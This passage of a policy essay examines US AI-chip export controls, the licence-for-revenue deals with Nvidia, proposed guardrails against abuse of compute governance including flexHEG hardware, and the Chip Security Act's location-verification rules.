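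Controls may therefore be better at preserving the leader's advantage than at containing a dangerous capability, which is a problem for anyone who justifies them by safety alone. Delaying the capability's spread is worthwhile if defenders use the time, for instance to get security fixes onto people's computers faster. Otherwise the public faces the same danger a few years later, and the largest developers keep their lead throughout.

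Falling prices for using AI don't remove that lead either. Gomes notes that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. A country can now use such a model cheaply, but this doesn't give it the means to train its own.

### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls seem to have lowered the quality of China's hardware. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by performance, because it relies on weaker models and has to work within the export rules. Sastry and colleagues expected buyers to make up for worse chips by buying more of them, and expected the controls to encourage a Chinese supply chain free of American involvement. James (2026) reports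 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the domestic market by August 2026. A second supply chain spreads control over AI hardware between two powers, but it also leaves each less able to restrain the other.

The Biden administration extended the approach to most of the world in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Framework. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and kept a near-ban on sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. All other countries faced quotas, which were larger for buyers that met security conditions. In an analysis for RAND, Heim examined whether export controls of this kind could create a worldwide AI ecosystem led by the United States. That goal goes well beyond keeping chips from an adversary, because it would make access to AI hardware depend on a country's relationship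 with Washington, even for countries that had done nothing wrong.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Officials objected that the framework burdened American companies and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. The second objection resembles the critics' complaint about concentration, although the administration had its own reasons for wanting to sell more chips.

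Broader licensing has since returned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced its rule against renting restricted chips abroad in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

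The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence to install chips in São Paulo, while a qualifying American competitor can install the same chips there without one.

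This has a plausible security reason, since the US government can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But in those five countries the rule gives an advantage to the kind of company that already owns most of the world's AI compute. The size of that advantage will depend on how quickly BIS grants licences to local firms. The exemption may affect concentration of power more than the restriction on Chinese customers does.

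### Selling permission to export

The US government has also used its licensing power to ask for money. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within earlier American limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

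By late 2025 the administration was willing to allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had personally asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

It is unclear how much money has been paid. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers he had informed the administration that the company would not pay the 15%, because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so any such payment is legally questionable.

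The H200 deal was slow to produce sales as well. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. James describes the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China was granting case by case. American officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

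These deals look like function creep, the use of a law or technology for purposes beyond the one that justified it. If a chip would endanger American security in Chinese hands, giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't make it safer. If the chip is harmless, there is no security reason to require permission to export it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips".

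Huang's testimony is only one side's account of the negotiations, and the administration could answer that it judged security first and asked for money afterwards. Selling to China might, for example, keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That is a serious argument, but it would justify allowing the sales without a payment. A president who negotiates the percentage also has a financial reason to approve exports that his officials might otherwise refuse.

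The deals gave power to the president and to companies large enough to bargain with him. A small chip designer would be unlikely to get a meeting with him. The deals relied on an ordinary export licence and didn't require a remote off-switch or an international registry.

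## Would the proposed safeguards prevent abuse?

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. The common idea is to aim controls at the largest risks and leave ordinary users alone, but each guardrail deals with a different kind of abuse:

| Guardrail | Abuse it would limit |
|---|---|
| Exempt small-scale computing and chips not built for AI | Control over individuals, universities and small firms |
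| Protect privacy, through narrow rules and technology that reveals little | Surveillance and leaks of trade secrets |
| Use compute controls only for harms that need prevention | Safety as a pretext for restricting ordinary activity |
| Review controls and thresholds at least once a year | Rules that outlive their purpose |
| Write legal safeguards into statute, such as judicial review and inspectors general | Arbitrary or self-serving decisions by officials |

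### Who the exemption protects

The case for the first guardrail is that AI chips are a tiny share of all chips and that only large companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues write that no "individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up" would reach that threshold.

At the speed and price that they assume, an H100 gets through about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour for $5.60. So

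cost = operations ÷ (1.07 × 10^18) × $5.60.

| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's threshold for models trained on biological sequences | 10^23 | 94,000 | $0.52 million | 4 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 18.7 million | $105 million | 2.1 years |
| The order's general threshold | 10^26 | 93.5 million | $524 million | 10.7 years |

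The general threshold therefore protected small users even better than the paper's figure of $100 million suggested. But a well-funded university lab could afford the half a million dollars it takes to reach the biological threshold. The government had a reason to set that threshold a thousand times lower, since the models it covers might help somebody design a biological weapon. But this means the exemption for small users lasts only until officials identify a danger that small users can create.

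Falling prices weaken the exemption too. Each dollar on the hourly price of an H100 adds about $94 million to the cost of a 10^26-operation run, so the run would cost $100 million at about $1.07 an hour. If operations per dollar double every two years, the cost falls from $524 million to $131 million after four years and to about $16 million after ten. A fixed threshold would then cover many more developers without a vote to extend it. Regulators could raise the threshold to compensate, but better algorithms also make a run of any given size more dangerous over time, so regulators would no longer see some of the runs they were worried about.

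Sastry and colleagues also concede that the line between AI chips and consumer chips may blur, for instance if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming processors. Sastry and colleagues would then want governments to rely more on other tools, but a frightened government might prefer to extend the controls to gaming processors.

### Proving compliance with one bit

To protect privacy, the paper recommends simple measures, such as checking only the direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute and limiting who can see what those buyers report. It also expresses hope for technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules, "perhaps just a single bit of information".

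Suppose a rule forbids unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations. A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip could count the operations, and the cluster could add up the counts and compare the total with the limit. The hardware would then sign a "yes" or "no" with a secret key, and the regulator would use a matching public key to check that the answer came from a genuine device. The developer's code, data and exact total would never leave the data centre. A precedent is the "information barrier" used in nuclear inspections, which confirms that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement without exposing its design.

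This would prevent a good deal of surveillance if it worked, but somebody also has to limit the questions. A series of *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, so a regulator who could keep changing the threshold in the question would need only twenty answers to pick out the size of a run from about a million possible values.

The technology does even less to restrain whoever writes the rule. A government could allow only approved companies to train large models, and chips could verify compliance just as discreetly. That discretion might even help an unfair rule survive, because companies would have fewer intrusive inspections to complain about.

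### Chips that their owners can refuse to answer

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, try to build restraints into the hardware itself. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their work on "flexHEGs", AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done or enforce rules on what it may do. Their measures against abuse include the following:

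- Users always know what they are verifying, and can refuse a demand that is illegal, for example.
- Several states must sign any change to the rules that the chips enforce.
- If chips need operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so no government can shut down a user alone.
- Small clusters can always run whatever their owners choose, and some approved workloads stay permitted for good.

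They also want the enforcement features kept off personal devices and suggest that states write limits on the system into national law or even their constitutions.

The right to refuse is the most interesting of these because it gives the owner some power over the inspector, but its value depends on how other states treat a refusal. Under the agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe, states would retaliate against a state that failed to prove compliance, and a justified refusal could look just like an attempt to hide a violation. Owners would need a court or neutral body to rule on the demand first. The right also doesn't help where chips enforce rules automatically, which is one reason to prefer systems that only verify compliance. Aarne and Petrie think such systems would add little to governments' existing power.

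Sharing control among states also creates risks. If any one of several governments can license a chip, a single reckless government can keep a dangerous user's chips running. If every government must approve new rules, one that has secretly found a way around the existing rules can block the fix and become the only state not bound by them. Aarne and Petrie raise this second risk themselves. They answer critics by arguing that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private and more multilateral. That argument is fair if the new system replaces export controls and intrusive reporting, but weaker if governments add it to them.

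### Vipra's case against controls in chips

Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) challenges the guardrails most directly. Vipra, who was then a fellow at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro and had read the compute paper, argues that controls in chips would be harmful even if engineers solved the privacy and security problems.

Part of the argument concerns function creep. Police forces introduced facial recognition to find missing children and ended up using it for mass surveillance. A government that can monitor and shut down dangerous computing can do the same to computing it finds inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with those it favours.

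Vipra also objects that owners would lose control of what they had bought. Digital locks on films, music and software let sellers restrict or delete products after the sale. The locks also made it harder for customers to switch suppliers and helped to concentrate several markets. Temporary licences for chips would similarly let a chip designer or the US government decide what a company or university may train. New competitors would suffer most, in a market that is already highly concentrated.

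Because all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, Washington could make hardware controls a condition of export and so set terms for AI development worldwide. Supporters say the controls would help rival states trust each other. Vipra replies that other countries could not check whether the United States was also making unmonitored chips for itself, or had kept secret access to the chips it exported. States need some trust before they sign an agreement, and controls imposed by one side are a poor way to build it. China and others would also have more reason to make their own chips. The controls might then fail at their original purpose while governments and companies kept their new powers at home.

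The proposed safeguards would reduce some of the risk of abuse. A law that lists permitted uses makes function creep harder, because officials must ask the legislature for more power. Exempting small-scale computing would protect most owners, but large owners would still lose control of their chips. A legislature can also lawfully approve one extension after another, and each may seem small once the equipment is in place.

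The proposed safeguards barely address people outside the country that regulates the chips. Sastry and colleagues present inspectors general, public consultation and the other procedural safeguards as steps a country could take "domestically". People in Nairobi can't vote for the legislators who oversee the American regulator, and a company there may have no standing in American courts. The flexHEG proposals come closer to protecting foreigners, because several states would have to approve the rules. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This is meant to guard against the secret access that worries Vipra. Neither idea would help if one government imposed its own design first.

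Vipra's critique has a weakness. If other countries respond by building independent chip industries, the United States will not be able to dictate terms to the world for long. Vipra would welcome parallel development, which could give users more choice and make companies easier to regulate. But parallel development would also make it harder to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Vipra dismisses "vague fears over national security" and says little about that risk.

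### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, allows a more concrete test. It would make exporters of AI chips help the government detect smuggling. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains why chip smuggling is hard to stop. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, where US law enforcement finds it much harder to detect a diversion or intervene. A chip may also go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling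 schemes. By one estimate, over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected.

Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" location verification met these criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

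In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, found that chipmakers could probably add such checks cheaply through software alone.

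The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports an account by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that company representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

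*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, raises a better objection, which is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That limitation is good for privacy, but it creates pressure to identify users, especially now that American rules cover remote access.

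Congress seems likely to pass some version of the bill soon. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His was the last approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final wording had not appeared by 4 December and may differ from the text Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

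### How the Act measures up

Huizenga's text largely meets the first guardrail. It covers only chips meant for data centres, leaves out central processors and network switches, and requires the Commerce Secretary to keep updating the definition so it stays that narrow. But it sets no minimum quantity, so it would cover a foreign university with a handful of data-centre chips.

It also exempts every chip inside the United States. An August 2025 version in the U.S. House of Representatives had required location verification for every exported chip. The newer text is more flexible and would let exporters comply through on-site audits, pings, or periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. Those statements must come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable. This favours American firms, because an American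 cloud company could vouch for its own chips abroad, while a local competitor would need official approval to do so.

The privacy protections are mixed. A ping reveals a chip's rough location but not what it is computing, so the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, maintains that pings would not enable government surveillance. But Huizenga's text also lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or guards one. This record would serve many of the same purposes as the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues sketched, but one government would hold it. The Secretary must "prioritize" confidentiality when designing later, enhanced mechanisms, but the text sets no limit on how long the department may keep the record and doesn't bar other agencies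 from using it.

The government already tracks some chips without such a law. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed location devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A published rule would at least tell owners what to expect. Nvidia has also acted without such a rule, announcing on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. None of the five guardrails would bind a company that imposed tracking on its own initiative.

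The third guardrail reserves compute controls for harms that need prevention. The Act arguably meets it, since smuggling could help a rival military or a reckless developer, and checking where a chip is restricts its owner far less than deciding what the chip may compute. But the list of forbidden destinations includes any "other country determined by the Secretary". The Secretary could add a country because of a trade dispute, and the same tracking system would then enforce the new policy. The payment deals over chip sales to China make this worry plausible.

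Reviews would begin two years after the Act became law and continue annually for three more years. That is slower than the yearly review that Sastry and colleagues recommend, and it stops after the fifth year, although the tracking requirement has no expiry date. Officials would have to consider which "enhancements" the mechanisms need and weigh costs and new security flaws, but they wouldn't have to ask whether the system was still necessary. They may have little time to ask anyway, because CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by Congress's budget office, projects that the work would need only ten additional full-time employees, who would also write the rules and process licences.

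The legal safeguards are the weakest part. The text does require public consultation, a published draft of the rules and reports to Congress. It says that nothing in it should be read "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. That wording means the Secretary doesn't have to require these features, but it doesn't stop the Secretary from doing so. Another provision allows the Secretary to require enhanced mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent "unauthorized use". The technical step would be small, since Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that mature methods can already restrict where a chip works. Replacing "direct" with "permit" would close much of this gap.

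Huizenga's text allows almost no judicial review. It adopts section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export control decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. Constitutional challenges remain possible, but a foreign chip owner would find them hard to bring. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills bound for the defence package, would place a stronger check on officials by giving Congress 30 days to block licences for certain advanced chip sales.
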